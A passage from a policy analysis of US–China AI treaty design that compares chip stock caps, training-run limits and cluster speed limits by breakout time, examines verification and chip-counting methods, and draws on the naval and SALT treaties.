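Assuming zero mobilization time is most realistic under a run limit, because developers could keep large clusters together for permitted runs. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* reports that SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, as many as the whole Chinese reserve in the example. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and stood at 300,000 in June 2025. If that pace continued, the largest site would hold about 1.6 million by late November 2026, more than the American reserve.

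A country could also combine several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* finds that developers could spread a huge run across distant data centers without making it much longer, though the engineering would be more complex.

Without suitable sites, mobilization could take longer than the training run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the typical time to build a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips at one to two years. The first version of Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, took 122 days to build. If both countries needed 122 days before they could start, the breakout times today would be 143 days for the United States and 267 for China. The gap would still be 124 days, but the United States would be less than twice as fast instead of seven times as fast. A treaty that broke up large training clusters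 would therefore make a big chip stock less useful for breaking out, even if it removed no chips.

### Noticing and responding in time

A long breakout time helps only if the other country can use it. Suppose inspectors take an average of 90 days to discover a forbidden run, with the same chance of success each day, and the other country then needs 30 days to stop it. These figures are illustrative. If the run takes T days, and T is more than 30:

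**chance of stopping the run = 1 − e^(−(T − 30) ÷ 90)**

| Rule | Chance of stopping an American run | Chance of stopping a Chinese run |
|---|---|---|
| Run limit alone, or a freeze, today | 0% | 72% |
| Run limit alone, after a year of growth | 0% | 27% |
| 90% cut for both | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| Equal cap at 2 million | 72% | 72% |
| Equal cap at 14 million, once China reaches it | 0% | 0% |

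Under a run limit alone, the United States could probably stop a Chinese run that broke the limit today, but China would have no chance of stopping an American one. A Chinese negotiator who cared only about which models were permitted would favor the same run limit for both countries, but one who worried about what would happen if the United States abandoned the limit would also want it to hold fewer chips.

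Better inspections would not solve China's problem. Even if China learned of an American run immediately, it would have only 21 days to act, and a year later only eight. An American government could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors. China would know at once, but 30 days would still be too slow.

The response time depends on who is cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown of a monitored site reliable because the operator can cut the power to every chip from one point. A shutdown would work against a company whose government wanted to stop it. If the government was breaking the agreement, it would control the building, so the other country would have to use pressure or force.

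The United States could use its 124 days to overtake a Chinese project, but there would then be two forbidden models instead of one. An official who mainly feared Chinese dominance might accept that, but MIRI and others who fear the technology itself would not.

### How growing stocks shorten the warning

A run limit without a stock cap gives less protection as time passes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it that both agree to stop improving their AI, while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would reach the leader's level in 12 months. If it resumed after both had complied for a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the gap between their models would look the same throughout.

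The breakout formula would give a steeper fall, because four times as many chips finish a run of fixed size in a quarter of the time. Gan models research as a whole and assumes that it goes only twice as fast with four times as much computing power. Most of the follower's early progress also comes from what it learns from the leader, which extra chips don't speed up.

As the warning time shrinks, inspectors have to find a secret project sooner, so inspections cost more. In Gan's example, both countries would find them worth the cost for about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to nearly 32 months, while computing power that doubles every three months instead of six shortens it to about 11. Gan chose the values that each country places on winning and on avoiding a catastrophe for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, though the direction of the effects is more reliable. In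 the model, the warning time shrinks because computing power grows, so freezing both countries' chip stocks would keep it from shrinking.

The model may also exaggerate the danger from a follower, because it counts catching up with the paused leader as decisive. In one version, the follower cheats from the first day and passes the leader during a three-year pause, but after restarting, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first.

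Inspections can deter cheating even if they might not catch it, because discovery sets off a race and deprives the cheater of the advantage it wanted. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter the follower. If the same threshold applied to the illustrative odds above, the 72% chance of stopping a Chinese run would deter China today, but the 27% chance after a year of growth would not. Nothing would deter the United States under a run limit alone.

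Equal chip stocks make inspection harder. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An equal cap may be the easiest rule to defend as fair, but it would need better inspections than an agreement that left one country well ahead.

### Building more chips during a pause

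Some supporters of a pause would still let chip stocks grow. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes in its Plan A that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause, Semafor reports. In the plan's scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, defends the extra chips on safety grounds. Developers with plenty of computing power could use safer but less efficient methods. Governments could also keep chips from secret projects more easily than they could stop research findings from leaking. But the essay calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because they would make a race faster and more dangerous if the deal collapsed.

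Its remedy is to build new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could easily defend chips so close to its rival, so each would destroy its own as it withdrew. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves, split in roughly the same proportion as their stocks before the deal. If those reserves were a tenth of the illustrative stocks, the breakout times would be 207 and 1,447 days, the same as after a 90% cut.

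The United States would keep its seven-to-one advantage in such a collapse, and China would avoid facing an American stock that had grown for years. But the plan works only if both countries destroy their chips. A government planning to break out would have good reason to use the chips first, and a large enough site could finish a run in days, possibly before the host's army could act.

According to the essay, a collapse is more likely than successful secret cheating. It cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years, and it gives a secret project around a 20% chance of overtaking the deal. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, say that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. Each country would therefore already know where most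 of the other's breakout reserve was.

A secret project would be slower. The essay reports an estimate that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power to one. Out of a world total of 19 million H100-equivalents, that is 95,000, and they would take about ten months to perform 10^27 FLOP.

### Setting the limits by breakout time

Negotiators could agree on how much warning they want and then set limits that provide it, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did for enriched uranium. Some advocates of a pause want a breakout time of at least two to three years, which leaves a wide margin because AI progress is hard to predict. If breakout took one year instead of an estimated three, governments would still have time to act.

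The breakout formula gives the ceiling on chips for a given target. The figures in the table apply if a country diverts 10% of its stock to a run of 10^27 FLOP and can start immediately.

| Target breakout time | Largest national stock (H100-equivalents) | Cut for the United States | Cut for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 793,000 | 94% | 60% |
| 2 years | 396,000 | 97% | 80% |
| 3 years | 264,000 | 98% | 87% |

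A common target for breakout time has the same effect as an equal cap, because the same number of chips gives either country the same breakout time. The United States would therefore lose its lead in chips as well as nearly all of its stock. If two years were only a minimum, the countries could keep the seven-to-one ratio, but China would have to cut its stock to about 57,000 chips. It would then need 14 years to break out while the United States would need two, and Beijing would be unlikely to regard that as equal protection.

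The ceiling would also have to keep falling to meet the target, unless the agreement stopped research into better training methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the two-year ceiling of 396,000 would have to drop to 132,000 after one year. Advocates of this approach accept that the limits would need to change, and would tighten them if someone published a more efficient way to train models. Governments would find it much harder to destroy chips every year than to agree on one large cut.

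### Whether better models shorten a breakout

The limits on models and chips can substitute for each other. A country that broke out could continue training a permitted model instead of starting again, so it would need only the remaining computation. If the permitted model were smaller, more computation would remain, so a treaty could allow more chips for the same breakout time.

Suppose that dangerous models begin at 10^28 FLOP and the target is two years.

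| Largest permitted model (FLOP) | Computation still needed (FLOP) | Largest national stock (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 9 × 10^27 | 3.6 million |
| 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 | 2 million |
| 8 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 | 790,000 |
| 9 × 10^27 | 10^27 | 400,000 |

Under the first of these ceilings, China could nearly double its illustrative stock, while the United States would have to give up about three-quarters of its chips. Under a ceiling of 400,000, both would have to make very large cuts. A stricter limit on models would therefore help China keep its chips, but would also prevent it from training larger models.

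A permitted model gives a large head start only when it is already close to the dangerous level. Some advocates want to destroy the most capable existing models to lengthen breakout times. In this example, destroying a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would raise the ceiling only from 3.6 million to 4 million chips. Even that may overstate the benefit, because a developer who wants a larger model often has to train it from scratch.

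Advocates also argue that good models help researchers build the next ones, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model would take less time than the fifth before it. Gan's model assumes a strong version of this effect. Research becomes ten times as productive over the period the model covers, and the second half of the progress takes about three months out of 18. Because the acceleration is an assumption, the model can't confirm the claim.

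With a fixed set of chips, an AI assistant could shorten a breakout only by speeding up mobilization, raising utilization or finding methods that need less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would cut China's breakout time from 145 days to 20 and the American time from 21 days to three. Scher and colleagues also warn that AI capable of automating much of AI research could find improvements that make up for restrictions on hardware.

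The claim is plausible, but nobody knows how much a particular model would raise the chance of such a discovery. That uncertainty justifies a longer target, but negotiators can't use it to work out how many chips they could safely allow in return for giving up a model.

### Limits on the speed of a cluster

A treaty could also slow a breakout by limiting the combined computing speed of the chips in a training cluster. It could use the same number as the limit on inference speed in *Keep the Future Human*, 10^20 FLOP/s. The inference limit alone would not slow a forbidden training run.

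A cluster at that limit, about 100,000 H100s, would take 289 days to perform 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilization, whichever country owned it. The largest site reached this size in September 2024 and had passed it by February 2025. Companies would therefore have to divide their biggest clusters, but they could keep all their chips.

This would give both countries the same breakout time as long as neither linked its clusters. The illustrative American stock would fill 140 clusters and the Chinese stock 20. If each country linked a tenth of its clusters, the American breakout time would fall back to 21 days with 14 linked, and the Chinese time would fall to 145 days with two linked. A speed limit therefore protects the slower country only if linking clusters takes a long time or is easy to detect.

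Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on bandwidth or delays between chips in five of the eight proposals they compared. If those limits were hard to remove, a country would have to replace equipment or move chips before it could start, which would add to mobilization time and reduce the advantage of having more chips. If engineers could remove the limits with a software change, the extra warning might last only a few days.

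### Why MIRI would leave the chips in place

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States could use a tenth of its chips to pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour, and China could do the same with a tenth of its own in about three and a half hours. The limit is deliberately low, so passing it would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same chips would take the United States 21 days and China 145 days.

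The draft bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, to keep chips where inspectors can watch them. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and almost 5,000 years to reach 10^27. A country that wanted to train a large model quickly would therefore have to hide a much bigger cluster or take over a monitored site.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones. They propose answering an open violation with diplomacy and sanctions, then possibly disrupting the project. Sanctions are unlikely to change a government's mind within 21 days, so deterring the United States would depend mainly on faster and more dangerous measures.

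MIRI estimates that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues kept the chips partly because an agreement that keeps them might be easier to achieve politically, and they concede they may not have found the best balance.

They argue that strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules should be enough to stop rogue states. This argument is less convincing for the United States and China, which would lead the enforcement. Neither could easily force the other to stop, and each would have far more chips than a typical rogue state.

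Decommissioning the supply chain would also change which country could break out first. Today's seven-to-one ratio reflects the chips the United States already has and its access to factories in Taiwan. If both were gone, the advantage would go to whichever country could rebuild a chip industry sooner.

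## Whether training runs and chip stocks can be counted

The breakout times above assume that each government knows how many chips the other has, but outside estimates of China's total range from under 2 million H100-equivalents to nearly 5 million. Inspectors would have to determine that total to enforce a stock cap, while to enforce a run limit they would have to find the chips and also learn what they were being used for. The run limit would be harder to enforce because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to serve customers.

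However, inspectors can enforce a run limit with a rougher chip count than a stock cap requires. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilization, so inspectors enforcing a limit of that size could ignore the site as long as nobody linked it to others. Under a stock cap, they would have to include its chips in the national total.

### Accounting for what the chips do

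Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method they call compute accounting. The operator of a data center keeps a record of its chips' work, and inspectors check the record. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip time, which nobody has verified, is too short for a forbidden run. One such run would take this share of a country's annual chip time:

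**share = run limit ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds in a year)**

The table applies the formula to the illustrative stocks of 14 million and 2 million H100-equivalents.

| Run limit (FLOP) | Share of American chip time | Share of Chinese chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.0006% | 0.004% |
| 10^25 | 0.006% | 0.04% |
| 10^27 | 0.6% | 4% |

To rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for about 99.4% of American chip time but only 96% of Chinese chip time. Even with identical inspections, China would therefore find it harder to confirm that the United States was obeying a run limit than the reverse. At 10^24 FLOP, the share of chip time that could go unaccounted for is so small that no record is likely to be accurate enough for either country.

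Inspectors could also check how chips are connected, which is easier to see than what they are computing. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they share a site, have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still send customers a model's written answers but could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model jointly with other groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to a developer's code.

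### Which methods are ready

Most plans for counting chips begin at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record new chips as they leave a few plants and follow them to their data centers. Counting Huawei's output would require similar access to factories in China.

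Each government would declare the sites where chips are already in use. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits.

Checking a declared training run takes more preparation. The developer saves copies of the model as training proceeds. Inspectors then choose a section of the run, repeat it from one saved copy, and check whether the result matches the next. To protect the developer's secrets, they would do this in a data center that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

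*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods by how close they are to practical use. The table gives the ratings for the most relevant ones.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of trade data | Roughly how many chips entered a country | Ready now |
| Physical inspection | How many chips are at a declared site | Ready now |
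| Power monitoring | Whether a large site is running | Ready now for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Where each new chip went | Near-term |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a training run was as described | Needs research |
| Metering inside the chip | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research |

Methods for counting chips are well ahead of methods for measuring the computing they do. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. Inspectors could therefore enforce a stock cap years before they could enforce a run limit with similar confidence.

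*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on data-center computing but could after five years of serious effort. It added that devices outside the chips might take only months to build and install. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such device, but the device is still a design and would not find undeclared chips.

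People could supply some of the missing evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology in or around the chips, and the other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation and can help enforce either kind of limit, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research advances.

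A channel between the two governments for serious AI incidents is much simpler to set up than a system for counting training runs or chips. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported on 16 November that this channel was not yet working and that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials.

### Why undeclared chips are the weakest point

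Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They then ask how each problem changes as violations require less computation.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the limit on training runs were lowered, the search for undeclared chips would fail first. A lower limit means that smaller sites can break the agreement, and these employ fewer people, leave fewer records and look more like ordinary buildings. They expect monitoring known chips and tracking new ones to remain manageable. Inspectors monitor known chips individually, so a lower limit doesn't by itself make any one chip harder to watch, and new chips come from a few large factories whatever the limit.

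The breakout formula shows how much the limit matters. These times assume that a site uses all its chips at 40% utilization.

| Chips at one site (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Finding the larger sites is probably enough to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, since a smaller site would take more than eight years to reach it. For the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would also need to find sites a tenth as large. The low limit allows for more error in judging which models are dangerous, but it requires inspectors to locate chips much more accurately.

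Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They warn that the 10,000 figure is based on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which would be the central problem in a treaty between the two countries.

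Sales records offer another way to estimate what is missing. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that named companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Chinese owners as a group hold another 1.12 million, and other owners, including small known companies and unknown owners, hold 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could identify many of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

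Even when a chip's buyer is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the 20.2 million. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation for diverting chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The allegations remain unproven, but a treaty inspector who compared the two numbers would know there was a discrepancy to explain.

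### How many chips China has

The 1.12 million chips attributed to China exclude smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from 10% to 80% of diverted chips could have been detected.

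Epoch AI checked the result with two separate estimates. The first, based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains, had a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The second, based on the gray market inside China, had a median of about 700,000 and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The medians are close enough to suggest that the central figure is reasonable, but the ranges are wide.

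If 660,000 is a third of China's total, as Epoch AI estimates, legal imports and domestic production supplied about 1.3 million. China's total at the end of 2025 could then have been from 1.6 million to 2.9 million. The American stock of 14 million chips would be almost nine times the low figure and less than five times the high one. Negotiators could therefore agree to freeze the existing ratio between the two stocks and still disagree by nearly a factor of two about what it was.

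Including rented chips makes the total even less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from earlier in 2026, estimated that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

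A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the requirements of China's models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate only to within a factor of ten.

ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented chips had fallen from more than a third of China's supply to about a fifth. If Chinese companies rent little more than the 1.2 million H100-equivalents assumed so far, their total supply would be about 6 million, more than twice the earlier estimate. Part of the increase comes from new chips, but ChinaTalk had also changed its model, so a treaty could not safely rely on either total without inspections.

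### Whose cap rented chips should count against

A Chinese company that rents American-owned chips in Malaysia could use up part of three different countries' caps, depending on the rule.

| The treaty counts chips by | Chips rented in Malaysia count against | Chips rented in Virginia count against |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia, if it has a cap | United States |
| Owner | United States | United States |
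| User | China | China |

In Epoch AI's ownership data, rented chips are counted as the cloud company's, while the November export rule depends on who uses them. An American negotiator would find it hard to argue that the same chips are Chinese under export controls but count toward no country's total under a treaty.

Counting chips by user would stop China from evading a cap by renting chips. But if the cap were set to include the chips China already rents, China could claim 3.2 million H100-equivalents in the example. It could then replace rented chips in Malaysia with the same number at home, where no foreign company could switch them off. A treaty could prevent this by giving China a separate allowance for rented chips that it could not use for chips at home.

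Breakout time depends on who would control the rented chips once the agreement failed. If China could use a tenth of its rented chips in addition to a tenth of its own, it would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, compared with 145 if the owners cut off access at the start. The American government could order a site in Virginia to stop serving a Chinese customer, so those chips should probably count against the American cap. For chips in Malaysia, the United States would depend on the cloud company or the host government to act.

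Rented chips may be easier to count than smuggled ones. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk reports that about 94% of the computing power at those sites is at three in Johor, a Malaysian state near Singapore. The new American rule also requires overseas data centers serving Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). A treaty could use the same records if Malaysia agreed to share them. Neither measure would help with sites that Epoch AI has not found.

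### What 500,000 hidden chips would be worth

Suppose that China has 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents in addition to the 2 million declared in the example, and that it uses all the hidden chips and 10% of the declared ones for a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP. Under a freeze, it would have 700,000 chips for the run and would finish in about 41 days. After a 90% cut to its declared stock, it would still have 520,000 chips for the run, 20,000 of them declared, and would finish in about 56 days. The United States, if it had declared all its chips, would need 207 days after the same cut.

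The next table also shows the case in which the United States hides 500,000 chips. Times are in days and exclude mobilization.

| Rule | China, none hidden | China, 500,000 hidden | United States, none hidden | United States, 500,000 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 145 | 41 | 21 | 15 |
| 90% cut for both | 1,447 | 56 | 207 | 45 |
| Equal cap at 2 million | 145 | 41 | 145 | 41 |

The same hidden chips matter more after a cut because they make up a larger share of what the cheater can use:

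**how many times faster the breakout becomes = 1 + hidden chips ÷ declared chips diverted**

Counting concealed chips, China's total stock would be 3.5 times its declared stock under a freeze and 26 times after a 90% cut. The US total would be about 1.4 times and 4.6 times its declared stock. Deep cuts therefore make concealment more valuable to both countries, but especially to China, which would have fewer declared chips left.

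Even with cheating, a breakout would take longer after the cut than under the freeze, but the two countries would finish in a different order. If China hid 500,000 chips and the United States hid none, China would still be slower than the United States under a freeze, but almost four times as fast after a 90% cut.

China would also have reason to worry about American cheating, although it would be the slower country either way. Assuming, as before, that a run takes 90 days on average to discover and 30 to stop, China's chance of stopping an American run after a 90% cut would fall from 86% to 16% if the United States had 500,000 hidden chips. The American chance of stopping a Chinese run would fall from nearly 100% to 25%. The real chances would probably be lower in both cases, since inspectors would probably take longer to discover a run at a site they didn't know about.

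Hiding 500,000 usable chips would be difficult. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is higher than that, but those chips may not be in clusters suitable for a large run, and Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that a country could easily conceal even one site with 100,000. The Plan A essay reports an estimate of 95,000 chips for a secret Chinese project, which may be more realistic. With that many, China would need 98 days under a freeze and 252 after a 90% cut, so the United States would still be faster in both cases, but only narrowly after the cut.

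China would match the United States if its hidden chips equaled the difference between the two countries' declared reserves. With 10% diversion, that would take 1.2 million hidden chips under a freeze but only 120,000 after a 90% cut. The smaller figure is less than half of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of how many chips smugglers had already brought into China.

The rule chosen would also affect how many chips each government declared. Under a freeze based on verified holdings, each chip a country declares raises its ceiling, so China would have good reason to reveal its smuggled chips if it could keep them. Under a 90% cut, it would keep only one of every ten it revealed. An equal cap at 2 million would give the United States the stronger reason to hide chips, because it would otherwise have to surrender 12 million.

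An American negotiator could therefore tie the size of the cuts to the accuracy of the count. If inspectors could establish that China had no more than 300,000 hidden chips, both countries could cut their declared stocks by up to 75% without letting China break out first. If inspectors could establish only that China had no more than 660,000, the largest safe cut would be 45%.

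## What naval and nuclear treaties show about limits on each weapon and on totals

Governments have tried limiting both individual weapons and totals for warships and nuclear weapons, and countries often responded to one limit by expanding what it didn't cover. In the 1920s, a limit on the size of each cruiser set off a race to build more cruisers of exactly that size. In the 1970s, a freeze on the number of missile launchers still allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to put more warheads on each missile.

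### Two limits on battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the size of each battleship and the total tonnage of each battle fleet. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it to stop an expensive race to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), banned new capital ships above 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 16 inches. It capped each fleet's total tonnage at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. If all their ships were the maximum size, the United States and Britain could have 15 each and Japan nine.

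Because the ceilings counted tons, a navy could not strengthen its fleet by replacing each small battleship with a big one. A stock cap counted in H100-equivalents would likewise prevent a country from adding computing power by replacing each weak chip with a powerful one. The treaty also restricted improvements to existing ships. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but with few exceptions they could not fit larger guns.

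The ratio favored the United States and Britain, and Japan's naval leaders disagreed about accepting it. Many officers wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. But Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō saw that mutual limits could help Japan by shrinking the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. His case was strong because Japan could hardly have expected to keep 60% of the American tonnage if both countries had built without limits. Japan's economy was 18% the size of America's, according to *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article. The treaty also barred new American bases and fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, which made it harder for the American navy to fight near Japan.

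A freeze on chips would be less favorable to China. China's economy is well over half the size of America's, but a freeze at seven American chips for every Chinese one would leave it with only 14% as many chips. Katō's argument would persuade Beijing only if it expected to fall even further behind without a treaty.

The final totals also depended on bargaining over individual ships. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes how Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, while the Americans completed two more ships and the British won the right to build two. Negotiators setting chip caps could expect similar bargaining over smuggled and rented chips.

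### The race to build cruisers

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser, a warship smaller and faster than a battleship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it set no limit on total cruiser tonnage. The maximum soon became the standard size. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, a history from GlobalSecurity, Japan announced a major building program in 1922 and the other four powers soon followed. The 1930 London treaty records an American plan for fifteen heavy cruisers totaling 150,000 tons, or 10,000 tons each.

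Nobody intended to start this race, but it helped the countries with smaller battleship allowances. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* explains that France and Japan made up for their smaller allowances with cruisers and submarines.

A limit on single training runs without a cap on chip stocks would leave a similar gap, but it would probably favor the stronger country, the United States. Japan gained in the 1920s because it built cruisers while the much richer United States was slow to do so. Today, American companies are already adding chips faster than Chinese companies.

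After talks in Geneva failed in 1927, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of the smaller ships. The table shows the ceilings in tons, from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and Japan's share, calculated from those figures.

| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's total as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
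| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Separate ceilings let the United States build more heavy cruisers to escort its battle fleet and Britain build more light ones to patrol its empire. Japan came close to 70% overall. The United States also agreed not to complete its last three heavy cruisers before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively, so until 1936 it would have at most 15 to Japan's 12.

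Some naval ceilings were higher than existing fleets. *The London Naval Conference*, from the British history museum Eden Camp, notes that the United States began building to reach its cruiser allowance. An equal cap on chips, set well above China's present stock, could likewise give Beijing a target to build toward.

### Why Japan left

The better ratios did not satisfy Japan, which resented its second-class status, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, so the totals expired at the end of 1936. At a new conference in London, Japan asked for the same ceiling as the United States and Britain, and walked out when they refused.

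The United States, Britain and France then signed a treaty that limited the size of each ship but set no totals. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, allowed up to 35,000 tons for a battleship, 23,000 for an aircraft carrier and 2,000 for a submarine. Governments also had to share their building plans every year and describe each ship at least four months before starting work on it. Limits per ship were easier to agree on because they applied equally to every navy, so no country had to accept a lower rank.

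But the treaty could not restrain a country that stayed outside it. It lowered the limit on battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 if any of the Washington powers refused to accept the change by April 1937. Japan refused, and that year it secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. In 1938 the treaty powers raised their own limit on battleship tonnage to 45,000 tons. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Britain had already designed its first new battleships around the 14-inch limit.

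Japan still could not match the United States at sea after leaving the naval treaties, because the United States could build far more ships. In 1940, Congress authorized expanding the navy by about 70%. When a cap on totals ends, the country that can build faster benefits. An expiry date on a chip freeze would therefore help China only if its chip industry had caught up by then.

### The missile freeze of 1972

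The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year agreement in 1972 that froze American and Soviet missile launchers at unequal numbers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives 1,054 silos for American intercontinental missiles and 1,618 for Soviet ones. The United States also had 656 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union 740, which brought the totals to 1,710 and 2,358, a Soviet advantage of 38%. Either country could add more at sea, up to a fixed maximum, only by retiring older launchers.

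Supporters in Washington thought the Soviet advantage would grow without the agreement. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which set out the American case for the agreement, estimated that Soviet shipyards could produce enough submarines in five years to carry over 1,000 missiles, while the agreement allowed 950. The United States had no comparable program ready, so it gave up little by accepting the freeze. Critics instead compared the totals the agreement allowed each country. One critic, in testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), complained that supporters were defending the agreement mainly for the better ones that might follow. A chip freeze could cause the same dispute, because which country it favors also depends on what would happen without it.

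The United States was also fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each strike a different target (MIRVs), an advantage the launcher count did not measure. The text in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) sets no limit on warheads per offensive missile and expressly permits modernization. The two governments agreed only that silos would not grow by more than 10 to 15%.

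By the late 1970s, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles that typically carried ten. Together, these 1,046 missiles could carry about 6,600 warheads without violating the freeze on launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Its missiles were larger, and some could carry ten warheads, so the freeze left it plenty of room to catch up.

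Even a chip stock cap measured in H100-equivalents would have a similar weakness, because better training methods would let developers build more capable models with the same computing speed.

### The demand for equal numbers

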